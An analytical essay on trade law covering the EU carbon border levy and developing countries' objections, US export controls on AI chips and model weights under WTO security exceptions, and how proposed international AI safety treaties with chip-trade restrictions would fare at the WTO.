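The argument starts from the Paris Agreement, under which each country writes its own climate pledge. India might keep its pledge by planting forests and building solar farms, and cut emissions from its steelworks later. If the EU then charges for the carbon emitted in making Indian steel, exporters pay for a choice that the agreement left to India. India called this "imposing a unilateral vision of how to combat climate change".

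The climate treaties also rest on common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that all countries must protect the climate but that richer ones, which caused most past emissions, should do more. The EU's border charge per tonne of carbon is the same for a steelworks in Odisha as for one in Ohio. In India's view, the charge therefore removes the differences in responsibility that governments negotiated at climate conferences.

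China and Colombia sent the committee milder papers in March 2023. China warned against "green trade barriers" without naming the EU. It wanted any government that imposes such a measure to explain the measure's legal basis, its link to the environmental aim and its effect on developing countries. Colombia wanted the committee to agree on principles, including differing responsibilities, before it debated particular measures. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have also jointly criticised the levy, according to S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). In December 2023 Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the African Development Bank, said the levy could cost Africa up to $25 billion a year.

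The complaint about costs is much older than the levy. India's Department of Commerce's *The Study of the Effects of Environmental Measures on Market Access* (2000), a paper for the same committee, gives examples. Small Indian firms would have had to replace a banned preservative with one that cost seven times as much. Each pesticide test cost tea exporters $234. Meeting the criteria for a voluntary eco-label for shoes could cost a third of the export price. These costs fall hardest on small firms, because a laboratory charges the same to test a small consignment as a large one.

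India does not want the WTO to respond by writing green trade rules. Anuradha, Kher and Ganti report in *Trade and Sustainability Imperatives for India to consider for MC14* that India still treats the environment as a mainly non-trade issue at the WTO. India wants the environment committee to discuss technology transfer instead, and in a 2023 paper it proposed a fund to pay the extra cost of cleaner technology.

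### Rio, the climate convention and special treatment

Critics' clearest support is Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under that principle, countries should avoid unilateral action on environmental problems outside their own jurisdiction, and should base measures to address global problems on an international consensus "as far as possible". The declaration isn't binding, and "as far as possible" leaves room for a government to act alone if it has tried to negotiate and failed. The Appellate Body cited Principle 12 in the shrimp case and similarly required serious negotiation but not a finished treaty.

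Article 3.5 of the UN climate convention borrows the chapeau's wording and is part of a binding treaty. But it helps the critics less, because it applies to climate measures "including unilateral ones", which implies that some unilateral measures are acceptable. At the 2025 climate conference in Belém, governments agreed to hold yearly dialogues on trade, where critics can raise their objections but cannot get a ruling.

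WTO law has its own version of differing responsibilities, called special and differential treatment. India relies on the preamble to the WTO's founding agreement, which recognises that members have different needs "at different levels of economic development". The operative rules are weaker. The WTO's agreements on technical rules and food safety require governments to take account of developing countries' needs, but a government can do that and still decide against the exporter. The *Biotech* panel rejected Argentina's claim under the food safety agreement for this reason in 2006. *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026) reports that ministers at Yaoundé adopted a decision on enhancing the special and differential treatment provisions.

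The Enabling Clause of 1979 allows rich countries to charge developing countries lower tariffs than they charge everyone else, but does not require it. The EU could perhaps use the clause to exempt the least developed countries from the carbon levy, though it would first have to show that the clause covers this kind of charge.

### The charge on one tonne of steel

EU steelworks must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Since 1 January 2026, EU importers have owed certificates for the emissions from making the steel they bring in, at a price that follows the price of allowances. The levy also covers aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. Before 2026, importers only had to report emissions. They cannot pay for 2026 imports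 until February 2027, when the EU starts selling certificates.

For one tonne of steel, the sum is roughly:

charge = (emissions − free-allowance adjustment) × certificate price − carbon price already paid abroad

Importers get a discount because EU steelworks still receive many of their allowances free. The EU bases its benchmark on a relatively clean plant and in 2026 gives steelworks 97.5% of the allowances that the benchmark implies. That share falls to zero in 2034, and the importer's discount falls with it.

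Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a plant emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes and a certificate costs €80. The discount in 2026 is 1.4 × 0.975 = 1.365 tonnes, so the importer pays for 0.835 tonnes, or about €67 on a tonne of steel that sells for €650. An EU plant with the same emissions would need allowances for the same 0.835 tonnes.

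| One tonne of steel | Emissions charged (tonnes) | Charge | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, verified emissions | 0.835 | €67 | 10% |
| 2026, same plant, after €22 of carbon tax at home | 0.835 | €45 | 7% |
| 2026, no verified data, default value of 2.8 | 1.435 | €115 | 18% |
| 2034, verified emissions, same certificate price | 2.2 | €176 | 27% |

The default value applies when the exporter has no suitable verified data. American officials say it includes a punitive markup, according to Akin. Some penalty is necessary, because otherwise the dirtiest plants would never report their real emissions. But a small mill that can't afford a verifier could pay far more than a large one with identical furnaces, which is similar to the old complaint about tea tests.

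The EU deducts any carbon price paid abroad from its border charge, so a government can keep the money at home by taxing carbon itself. China has already extended its emissions market to steel, cement and aluminium. The EU gives no deduction for the cost of other policies, such as efficiency standards. India's argument about different policy choices has some force here, but less than it first appears, because a plant that regulators have forced to clean up has fewer emissions to pay for. The exporters who lose most are in countries that chose to cut emissions in sectors other than steel.

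### Who bears the cost

The EU buys about 27% of India's exports of iron ore pellets, iron, steel and aluminium, worth $7.4 billion in 2023, according to ThePrint. Rediff's *India Raises Concerns Over Protectionist Trade Measures at WTO* equates the levy with a tax of 20–35% on selected imports from January 2026. On the figures above, a plant with verified emissions would pay about half of that 20% minimum this year. The 20–35% estimate is more plausible for a dirtier plant, or for the years when most of the free allowances have gone.

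The importer pays the charge but may recover some or all of it by paying the exporter less. The amount it can recover depends on the price of steel in Europe, which should rise as EU steelworks lose their free allowances. If the price rises by €50 a tonne and the charge is €67, the exporter loses at most €17 a tonne. A mill with much lower emissions could gain, because its charge could be smaller than the price rise.

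India's 2023 paper cites a 2021 study by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, which modelled an EU levy at a carbon price of $44 a tonne. In the model, the levy cut carbon leakage (the emissions that move abroad, as a share of those cut at home) from 13.3% to 5.2%, but global emissions fell by only 0.1%. Developing countries' income fell by $5.9 billion, while developed countries' income rose by $2.5 billion. The loss is tiny next to developing countries' combined income, but it is concentrated in a few industries and places. Mozambique, for example, is one of the poorest countries in the world and has long sent much of its aluminium to Europe.

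Adesina's $25 billion estimate looks too high for the levy as it stands. At €67 a tonne, Africa would have to sell Europe more than 300 million tonnes of steel a year for the charge to reach that total, several times what the EU imports from the whole world. Aluminium and fertilisers would add to the charge, and lost sales can cost more than the charge itself, but the estimate would still make sense only if the levy covered far more goods.

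### Climate policy or protection?

India argues that the EU revealed a protectionist motive by applying the levy to trade-exposed industries such as steel and aluminium. This is weak evidence, because leakage happens only in industries that face foreign competition, so a government concerned only with the climate would have started with the same goods.

The EU's plans for the levy are better evidence on the charge of protectionism. A levy on steel raises costs for European firms that make screws, while a foreign screw-maker can buy untaxed steel and ship the finished screws. In December 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed adding about 180 types of product, such as bolts, tubes and metal furniture. EU governments raised this to about 200, and negotiations with the European Parliament were under way in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention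 Amendments*. The extension could be a response to leakage as easily as to lobbying. But the proposal would also let the Commission suspend the levy on a good if the levy's effect on prices severely harms the EU market. Mondaq describes no similar relief for severe harm to an exporting country.

Broader research on trade policy gives a mixed picture. Brandi and Morin (2023), in *Trade and the Environment*, cite a 2021 study by the economist Joseph Shapiro, which found that tariffs and other trade barriers tend to be lower for dirty goods than for clean ones. Applying similar barriers to both would cut global carbon dioxide emissions by 1–5%. If governments mainly used the environment as an excuse for protection, one would expect higher barriers on dirty goods. However, Morin, Dür and Lechner found in 2018 that trade agreements contain more environmental clauses when the signatories face strong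 import competition, as well as when they are democracies or care more about the environment. Both protectionism and environmental concern therefore seem to influence trade policy, and both may be behind the same law, since a steel company and an environmental group can support one levy for different reasons.

The chapeau of Article XX deals fairly well with measures with mixed motives, but it helps less when a measure is even-handed and poor exporters find it harder to pay for compliance.

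### Russia's complaint

Russia brought the first formal WTO challenge to the levy in May 2025, calling it a restriction set up "under the pretext of climate policy". The EU refused to hold consultations because of the war in Ukraine. The WTO created a panel at Russia's second request, on 25 September 2026, according to EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*.

Russia's economy ministry said in July that the EU was misusing the "green agenda" to give its own producers artificial advantages, TASS's *Russia appeals to WTO to resolve dispute over EU carbon regulations* reports. Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* sets out the main claims:

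- The levy breaches the most-favoured-nation rule, because its costs and paperwork may differ according to where a product comes from. For example, the EU exempts Norway and Switzerland, whose carbon markets are part of its own or linked to it.
- It breaches Article II of the GATT by adding a charge on top of the tariff ceilings the EU has promised. The EU can answer that the GATT allows a border charge equivalent to an internal tax. A panel would then have to decide whether a duty to hold allowances counts as a tax on steel.
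- The rules on registration, monitoring and reporting are import restrictions under Article XI.
- Free allowances are an illegal export subsidy.

An industry counts as at risk of leakage if its trade intensity multiplied by its emissions intensity exceeds 0.2. Trade intensity includes exports, so Russia argues in its subsidy claim that firms get free allowances partly because they export. But imports count too, so an industry that exports nothing could qualify if it faced enough competition from imports. This makes it harder to show that the benefit depends on exporting.

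India has joined the case as a third party, which lets it argue before the panel without being a complainant. China, Brazil, Indonesia, the United States and thirteen others have also joined, according to Financial Express' *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporers' interests*. On 9 November Russia's economy minister put the number of third parties at more than 20, Interfax's *Решетников сообщил об интересе участников ВТО к спору России с ЕС* reports. Some of them want to defend such levies, including the United Kingdom, which plans its own for next year. The US government is asking American companies whether it should take enforcement action against the EU's levy, so the objection to it is no longer confined to poorer countries.

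Russia is poorly placed to argue developing countries' case. The climate convention lists it as an industrialised country, so it can't easily invoke the principle that countries have differing responsibilities, and a panel rules only on the complainant's claims. The war could also distort the outcome. According to EEAS, the EU told the WTO in July that it had in effect suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. If the panel accepted that as a defence, it might never decide whether the levy is lawful for other countries. Whether or not the panel accepts it, the case could stall on appeal.

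*The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* concludes that the levy is broadly compatible with WTO law but does not adequately address countries' differing responsibilities. It recommends special treatment for the least developed countries. If the paper is right, India could lose the legal argument against the levy and still have a fair complaint about how it treats developing countries.

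### Forests

The EU's deforestation rule has drawn the same objection, though it imposes no levy. Under the rule, adopted in 2023, companies may sell coffee, cocoa, soya, palm oil, rubber, beef and wood in the EU only if no forest was cleared after 2020 to produce them. Companies must also supply the coordinates of the land where the goods were produced. India expects the rule to affect coffee, leather and paperboard exports worth $1.3 billion a year and calls the compliance duties "impractical, cumbersome and costly". In December 2025 the EU postponed the rule for a second time, to 30 December 2026 for larger companies.

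The cut-off date applies to everyone, but Europe cleared most of its forests centuries ago. A country that still has large forests gives up more by complying, even if its own law allows the clearing. However, Brandi and Morin cite research that trade drives 29–39% of the emissions from deforestation. In another study they cite, more than 90% of the deforestation linked to consumption in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Japan between 2001 and 2015 took place abroad. Those countries could hardly address their share of the damage without regulating imports.

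### When poorer countries asked for the ban

Some developing countries have sought environmental trade restrictions, and the strictest waste rules exist largely because poorer countries demanded them. African governments wanted the Basel Convention of 1989 to ban waste exports to their countries outright. When it did not, they adopted the Bamako Convention of 1991, which bans imports of hazardous waste into Africa. Developing countries then pressed the Basel parties to ban exports from richer countries. Several industrialised states resisted, but the proposal became the Ban Amendment.

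It would be odd to call this green protectionism, since the countries asking for the ban were also giving up the trade. But their interests varied. India's 2000 paper describes the largest battery recycler in the Philippines, which lost its supply of imported used lead-acid batteries because of the Basel rules. It then had to compete for local batteries with small, informal recyclers, which tend to lack environmental controls. A ban meant to protect Filipinos from foreign waste may therefore have raised the price of scrap for the dirtiest workshops and drawn more of it to them.

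Treaties can also spread the cost of compliance, as the Montreal Protocol did with its fund and longer deadlines for developing countries. The EU's carbon border levy does much less to help them. Since 2025 it has exempted importers that bring in under 50 tonnes of covered goods a year. This spares small European firms a lot of paperwork, but it helps exporters in developing countries only if their customers fall under that threshold.

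An exemption for the least developed countries would have little effect on the EU, because they sell it little steel. The main danger is rerouting, in which companies ship another country's steel through an exempt one. The EU already worries about a related trick called resource shuffling, in which a producer sends its cleanest steel to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere. Rules of origin could limit rerouting, but they would add paperwork for the exporters the exemption was supposed to help.

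### Unilateral measures and treaty measures

The charge of green protectionism is much stronger against a unilateral measure than against a treaty. The EU chose which goods its carbon border levy covers, set the default values and keeps the revenue, and no exporting country had a vote. Countries can bargain over such terms before they join a treaty, and they can ask for something in return, as developing countries did in the ozone negotiations.

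India has consistently objected to rules that richer countries write alone, and it has drawn on both trade law and environmental treaties to do so. In 2000 it wanted to challenge unilateral measures "through the supremacy of the multilateral trading system". During the Doha talks it tried to keep the list of protected treaty measures short. In 2023 it argued that the WTO "cannot and should not undermine" the specialised rules of environmental treaties, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier positions.

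The distinction between the two kinds of measure is weaker than India's argument requires. The EU can say that its levy carries out its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, which, as India says, leaves each party to choose its policies. Waiting for unanimous support would also give every large emitter a veto.

A treaty also doesn't guarantee that the people it harms have agreed to it. The Philippine recycler lost its supply of batteries even though its government was a party to the Basel Convention. Non-parties never agreed to the convention's trade bans, and some parties joined to keep their supplies. Brandi and Morin ask how far high-income countries use their bargaining power to impose their views through environmental clauses in trade agreements. A small country that accepts such a clause to keep its largest export market has legally consented, but it may have had little more choice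 than an Indian steel mill that has to find a verifier.

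## How WTO law treats present controls on AI chips and models

India accuses the EU of using the climate as a pretext for protecting its steelworks. China similarly accuses the United States of using national security as a pretext for protectionism in its controls on AI chips, and took the dispute to the WTO in December 2022. The chip controls raise different legal questions from the EU levy because they restrict exports rather than imports, and because the United States defends them under the security exception, GATT Article XXI, rather than the general exceptions.

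### The controls in late 2026

The United States already required licences to sell advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). On 19 November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It now also requires a licence to ship chips to any data centre in the world that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In January the US had begun to consider sales of some chips to China case by case, subject to a 25% tariff, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026).

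The Netherlands has controlled exports of advanced chip-making machines since 2023. In November it rejected a proposed American law that would tighten those controls, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

China requires licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. It has suspended its outright ban on selling them to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It still bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China has also suspended a wider set of rare-earth controls until 10 January.

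### Export licences under Articles XI and I

Chips are goods, so the GATT applies to them. Article XI names export licences among the restrictions it forbids. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) suggests that American lawyers could still argue that the drafters meant only licences used to share out a quota. Panels have read the article more broadly. In 1988 one found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports, in part by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 another held, in a case about Indian imports, that a licence requirement is a restriction if officials are free to refuse the licence. American officials can refuse a chip sale altogether, which restricts trade more than a three-month delay does.

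A later panel, in a dispute over Chinese raw materials, added that a licence does not breach Article XI if it only carries out a restriction that another GATT article justifies, and if officials do not have undefined discretion to refuse it. The American position under Article XI therefore depends on the security exception. Under WTO guidance, members must likewise report all their quantitative restrictions and name the WTO provision that justifies each one. This includes restrictions under the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Basel Convention, so a ban required by a treaty needs the same kind of justification as one a government chose for itself.

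Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, covers export formalities. A chip that needs a licence to go to Malaysia can normally go to Germany without one, which looks like a clear breach. Jaffe is less sure, because no adjudicator has applied Article I to export controls. He points out that the countries that challenged China's rare-earth restrictions did not invoke it. But China's quotas limited exports to all countries, so a rule against discriminating between them would have been little use to the complainants.

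The lack of rulings is probably due more to Article XXI. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing it export licences that it granted to others. GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 on security grounds, without deciding whether the licences breached Article I. In 2019 South Korea invoked both articles against Japanese controls on chemicals for making chips, but withdrew the case in 2023 before a panel ruled.

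The United States also claims the right to stop sales of chips made in Taiwan with American tools. Article XI forbids a member to restrict exports to another member, and its wording does not limit this to exports from the restricting member's own territory. China could cite that wording against the American rule, but no panel has ruled on this reading.

### The security exception, limb by limb

Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A member could use it to keep the intelligence behind a chip ban secret, but not to justify the ban itself.

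Under paragraph (b), a member may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- Subparagraph (i) covers nuclear materials such as uranium. Chips fall outside it, even if a weapons laboratory uses them.
- Subparagraph (ii) covers the arms trade, and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
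- Subparagraph (iii) covers action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) covers action that a member takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain international peace and security. In practice, these obligations come from binding decisions of the Security Council. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, the Council required all states to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. China's complaint cites that resolution as part of an export control system that countries recognise multilaterally. The Council has made no such decision about AI chips, and China could veto one. An ordinary treaty would not qualify, however many states joined it, because the obligation must come from the Charter.

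### How panels have read the exception

No WTO panel ruled on Article XXI until 2019. Russia had blocked road and rail shipments from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. The panel held that whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact that panels can check. It largely left Russia to define its own essential security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

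In 2020 a panel ruled on the identical exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which Saudi Arabia had invoked in a case brought by Qatar. The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It excused measures that stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, because they could plausibly be part of the effort to protect Saudis from terrorism and extremism. But it did not excuse Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate service that was stealing the broadcaster's channels, because it saw no plausible link between tolerating piracy and national security.

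In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had defended the tariffs as necessary to maintain industries that the military depends on, but the panels found no emergency in international relations. Another panel ruled that month against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It described an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states, and held that American concern about human rights in Hong Kong had not reached that level. The United States appealed all of these rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals, so none is binding.

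The United States holds that Article XXI is self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it decides whether it applies. On this reading, the words "which it considers" apply to all of paragraph (b), including the three listed situations. The panels' reading makes better sense of the text, because the list would restrict nothing if each government could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Jaffe reads the 1949 case as early support for a powerful exception, and it may be, but the GATT members voted on whether the United States had met its obligations, which suggests they thought they could judge the matter.

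### China's complaint

China filed its complaint against the chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel and aluminium rulings. The complaint relies mainly on Articles I and XI of the GATT. It also alleges breaches of the GATT's rules on publishing and administering trade laws, and of the agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. China argues that the United States has stretched the security exception to preserve its technological "leadership", a word China takes from the American export control statute.

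The United States agreed to talks but replied that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement can't review or resolve. It let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. China has expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, but according to Jaffe the dispute has not gone to a panel.

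China could have asked for a panel 60 days after requesting the talks. It probably sees little to gain, because the United States would block any ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. A ruling that narrowed Article XXI could also undermine China's own controls on minerals, which it defends partly on security grounds. Bargaining has worked better, as the two governments have traded suspensions of their controls since late 2025.

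### Do the chip controls pass?

The United States would struggle to show an emergency under subparagraph (iii). Its relations with China are tense but do not look close to a breakdown. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and expected to see him again in Miami in December. A panel more worried about Taiwan might disagree, since the panel that ruled on Russia allowed that an emergency could include a period of heightened tension or crisis.

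Subparagraph (ii), on military supply, suits the controls better. The panel on the Hong Kong labels observed that it describes an area of trade and doesn't require a situation of a certain gravity. Jaffe thinks it would probably cover the American controls and cites reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite them. But the subparagraph covers only trade carried on for the purpose of supplying a military establishment, and a Chinese company that buys chips to run a shopping site has no such purpose. Czechoslovakia raised this problem in 1949, warning that practically anything might be an element of "war potential".

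In 2021 the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed a test for drawing the line, as Jaffe explains. A panel would ask how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive it is, how widely it is used, and whether the country invoking the exception faces military tension. Chips built to military specifications would count as implements of war. For high-grade commercial chips, the panel would need evidence that they were likely to end up with the armed forces.

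Scholars therefore disagree about how far the exception reaches. A standard casebook by John Jackson and others treats it as settled that Article XXI allows export controls for national security reasons. Jaffe rates the American defence between a close call and likely to succeed. Michael Gaugh argued in 1995 that the American controls he considered nonessential were invalid. The main question is how much evidence a panel would demand about civilian buyers. Most of the chip controls pass if a real risk of diversion is enough, but many fail if the United States must show that particular sales supply the military.

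Several details of the American rules would matter to a panel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption in the November rule for computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. This exemption helps the United States show that it is not trying to stop all Chinese commerce. But in the five newly added countries, American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption from the licence requirement, while local buyers cannot, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States could say that it can police its own companies more easily, and China could say that the exemption gives those companies the market. The January tariff is harder to explain, because a 25% charge does not make it safer to sell a chip that would strengthen the Chinese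 military.

### Is a model a good or a service?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models. It never enforced the rule and formally removed the control in November 2026. Current American controls therefore apply mainly to the chips that models need, but WTO law on model weights would matter if a government tried again to restrict their export.

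Suppose a company in Norland can sell a model by shipping the weights on a disk, letting customers download them, or keeping them on its own servers and charging for access. The disk is a good, and remote access is almost certainly a service, because the weights never leave Norland and the customer pays for answers.

WTO members have never agreed whether a download is a good or a service. The customer gets the same copy that a disk would have held, which suggests that it is a good. But nothing passes through customs, and customs tariffs classify physical articles, which suggests that it is a service.

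If the download is a good, Norland's export licence requirement has to satisfy GATT Articles XI and I. If it is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead, and it has no general ban on export restrictions. Its main rules protect foreign services and their suppliers, not foreign customers, so a country whose firms could no longer use Norland's model would have little basis for a complaint.

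Import restrictions work differently. Suppose Norland blocks a foreign model because it considers the model unsafe. Under the GATS, a government's promise to open its market covers only the service sectors it has listed, but many governments listed computer services in the 1990s and may now be bound to admit foreign AI services that did not exist then. In the online gambling case, the Appellate Body held that a US commitment on recreational services covered gambling, even though American officials said they had never meant to include it. Norland could still invoke exceptions for public order, public morals and human life or health, or the GATS version of the security exception.

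The November rule involves both agreements. BIS (2026), the US agency that issued it, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this extends the controls from shipments of chips to the remote supply of computing power. But the rule still works by requiring a licence to move a chip. Singapore could therefore complain under the GATT if it lost a shipment because a data centre there served Chinese clients, even though the American concern was about a service.

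### The end of the ban on digital duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, and they kept renewing this moratorium for almost 28 years. At their March 2026 meeting in Yaoundé they failed to extend it because they could not agree on for how long, according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

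The lapse of the moratorium has a limited effect on AI controls because the moratorium covered only duties, not bans or licences. It also never settled whether a download is a good or a service. A government can now try to charge duty on downloaded weights, but its other trade commitments may prevent this. If the weights are a good, the government's tariff ceilings apply, and many countries have promised zero duty on software. If they are a service and the government has promised equal treatment in that sector, it can't tax foreign models more heavily than local ones. Many regional trade agreements also ban such duties among their members.

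### Source-code clauses and safety audits

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of allowing its sale. Negotiators wrote these clauses mainly to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over trade secrets, but the clauses could also restrict safety audits.

The agreement among the United States, Canada and Mexico that replaced NAFTA in 2020 has one of the broadest clauses protecting source code. It also covers algorithms "expressed in" that code. Regulators may still demand access for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they guard against disclosure. Suppose Norland had signed the same clause and required every developer to submit its training code before selling a model. A foreign developer could argue that a standing requirement for all models is not a *specific* examination. Norland could reply that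 it examines each model separately, but the developer would have a reasonable case.

The clause would interfere less with other kinds of audit. Norland could test how a model behaves without seeing any code. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because no programmer writes them, but a developer might claim that they are part of a protected algorithm. Norland could also audit its own companies freely, because the clause protects only software owned by people from the other countries in the agreement.

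Negotiators can avoid most of the problem by drafting better exceptions. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom, for example, lets regulators demand source code under laws that protect users' safety online. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in e-commerce talks among a group of WTO members, and the 2024 text does not contain one.

### Security controls and safety controls

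Governments can restrict the same chip for very different reasons, and the reason affects which defence is available.

| Reason for the control | Most likely defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To keep chips from a rival's armed forces | Article XXI(b)(ii) | Linking civilian sales to military supply |
| To respond to a war or a near-breakdown in relations | Article XXI(b)(iii) | A panel decides whether the emergency exists |
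| To carry out a binding Security Council decision | Article XXI(c) | Any permanent member can veto the decision |
| To keep a technological lead | None clearly fits | A lead is not one of the listed situations |
| To prevent accidents or criminal misuse | Article XX(b), on life and health | Proving necessity and fair treatment |

The American rules belong mainly in the first row. Their stated aim is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten national security and foreign policy interests, not to make AI development safer.

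A restriction meant to stop a laboratory from losing control of a dangerous model fits badly under Article XXI(b). The laboratory may have no military customers, and before an accident there may be no emergency in relations between states. Criminals who used a model to design a virus would not be a "military establishment" either.

The government would therefore probably have to use the general exceptions, which are more demanding. The security exception gives a government wide freedom to decide what is necessary, whereas under Article XX(b) the panel decides. The control would also have to pass the chapeau. Norland would find it hard to defend refusing chips to foreign laboratories for safety reasons if it let its own laboratories train similar models without limits. A licence would be easier to defend if any laboratory could get it by meeting the same standard for safety practices, such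 as independent testing. The American rules depend largely on where the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters, which can make sense for keeping chips from a rival's armed forces but is a poor guide to whether a laboratory is careful.

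## What the environmental record predicts for an AI safety agreement

The American chip controls serve national security, and no treaty requires them. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict trade in chips or models to make AI development safer. The proposed clauses on non-member countries resemble those of the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention, so the environmental record is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how such agreements would fare.

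### Trade clauses in the proposed agreements

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say many of its numbers are guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a closely related text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also put every cluster with more computing power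 than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities.

The trade rules depend on the goods and on where the buyer is.

| Goods | Buyer in a member state | Buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only by consensus of the Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China | Presumption of denial |
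| Other chips of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only if the coalition's technical body authorises it |

The notes to If Anyone Builds It explain that the rule on equipment is stricter because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. They also present access to chips as an incentive to join. If that incentive were too weak, members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. All the precedents that Scher and colleagues list for these rules come from arms control and export controls.

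*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators meet minimum safety standards. Certified countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones and could ban imports from them of goods "whose supply chains embody AI". The organization could also make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country would lose its certificate if it kept trading freely with uncertified countries.

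Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower version called a Secure Chips Agreement. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that country's rules for the most powerful AI systems.

No government has adopted any of these texts. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

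### Chips refused to a country outside the treaty

Suppose Norland and Sudland join the superintelligence treaty, and Estland, another WTO member, does not. A cloud company in Estland orders 2,000 AI chips from a Norland manufacturer. The order is worth about $60 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. Norland refuses an export licence, although it approved an identical order from Sudland a week earlier. Estland complains to the WTO.

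Estland can fairly easily show a breach of Article XI, and probably of the most-favoured-nation rule too, since Sudland got its licence. The treaty is not a defence by itself, because Estland never accepted it.

Norland would probably plead the security exception first. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, observe that panels focus much more on when a government may use the exception than on what it then does. Norland's difficulty is therefore qualifying for it. The Estland company doesn't supply an army, Norland's relations with Estland may be friendly, and an ordinary order for chips is far from an emergency. The exception would fit better if relations collapsed. The draft treaty lets members, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities where a non-member is trying to build superintelligence, and two governments at that point would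 plainly face an emergency.

Norland would then invoke the general exception for human life and health. If the panel accepts that the danger is real, few aims could be more important than preventing extinction. The palm oil panel asked only for a reasonable basis in the science, and Norland could show that many experts take the danger seriously. It would have more trouble linking this order to the danger. Estland would quote Scher and colleagues, who concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

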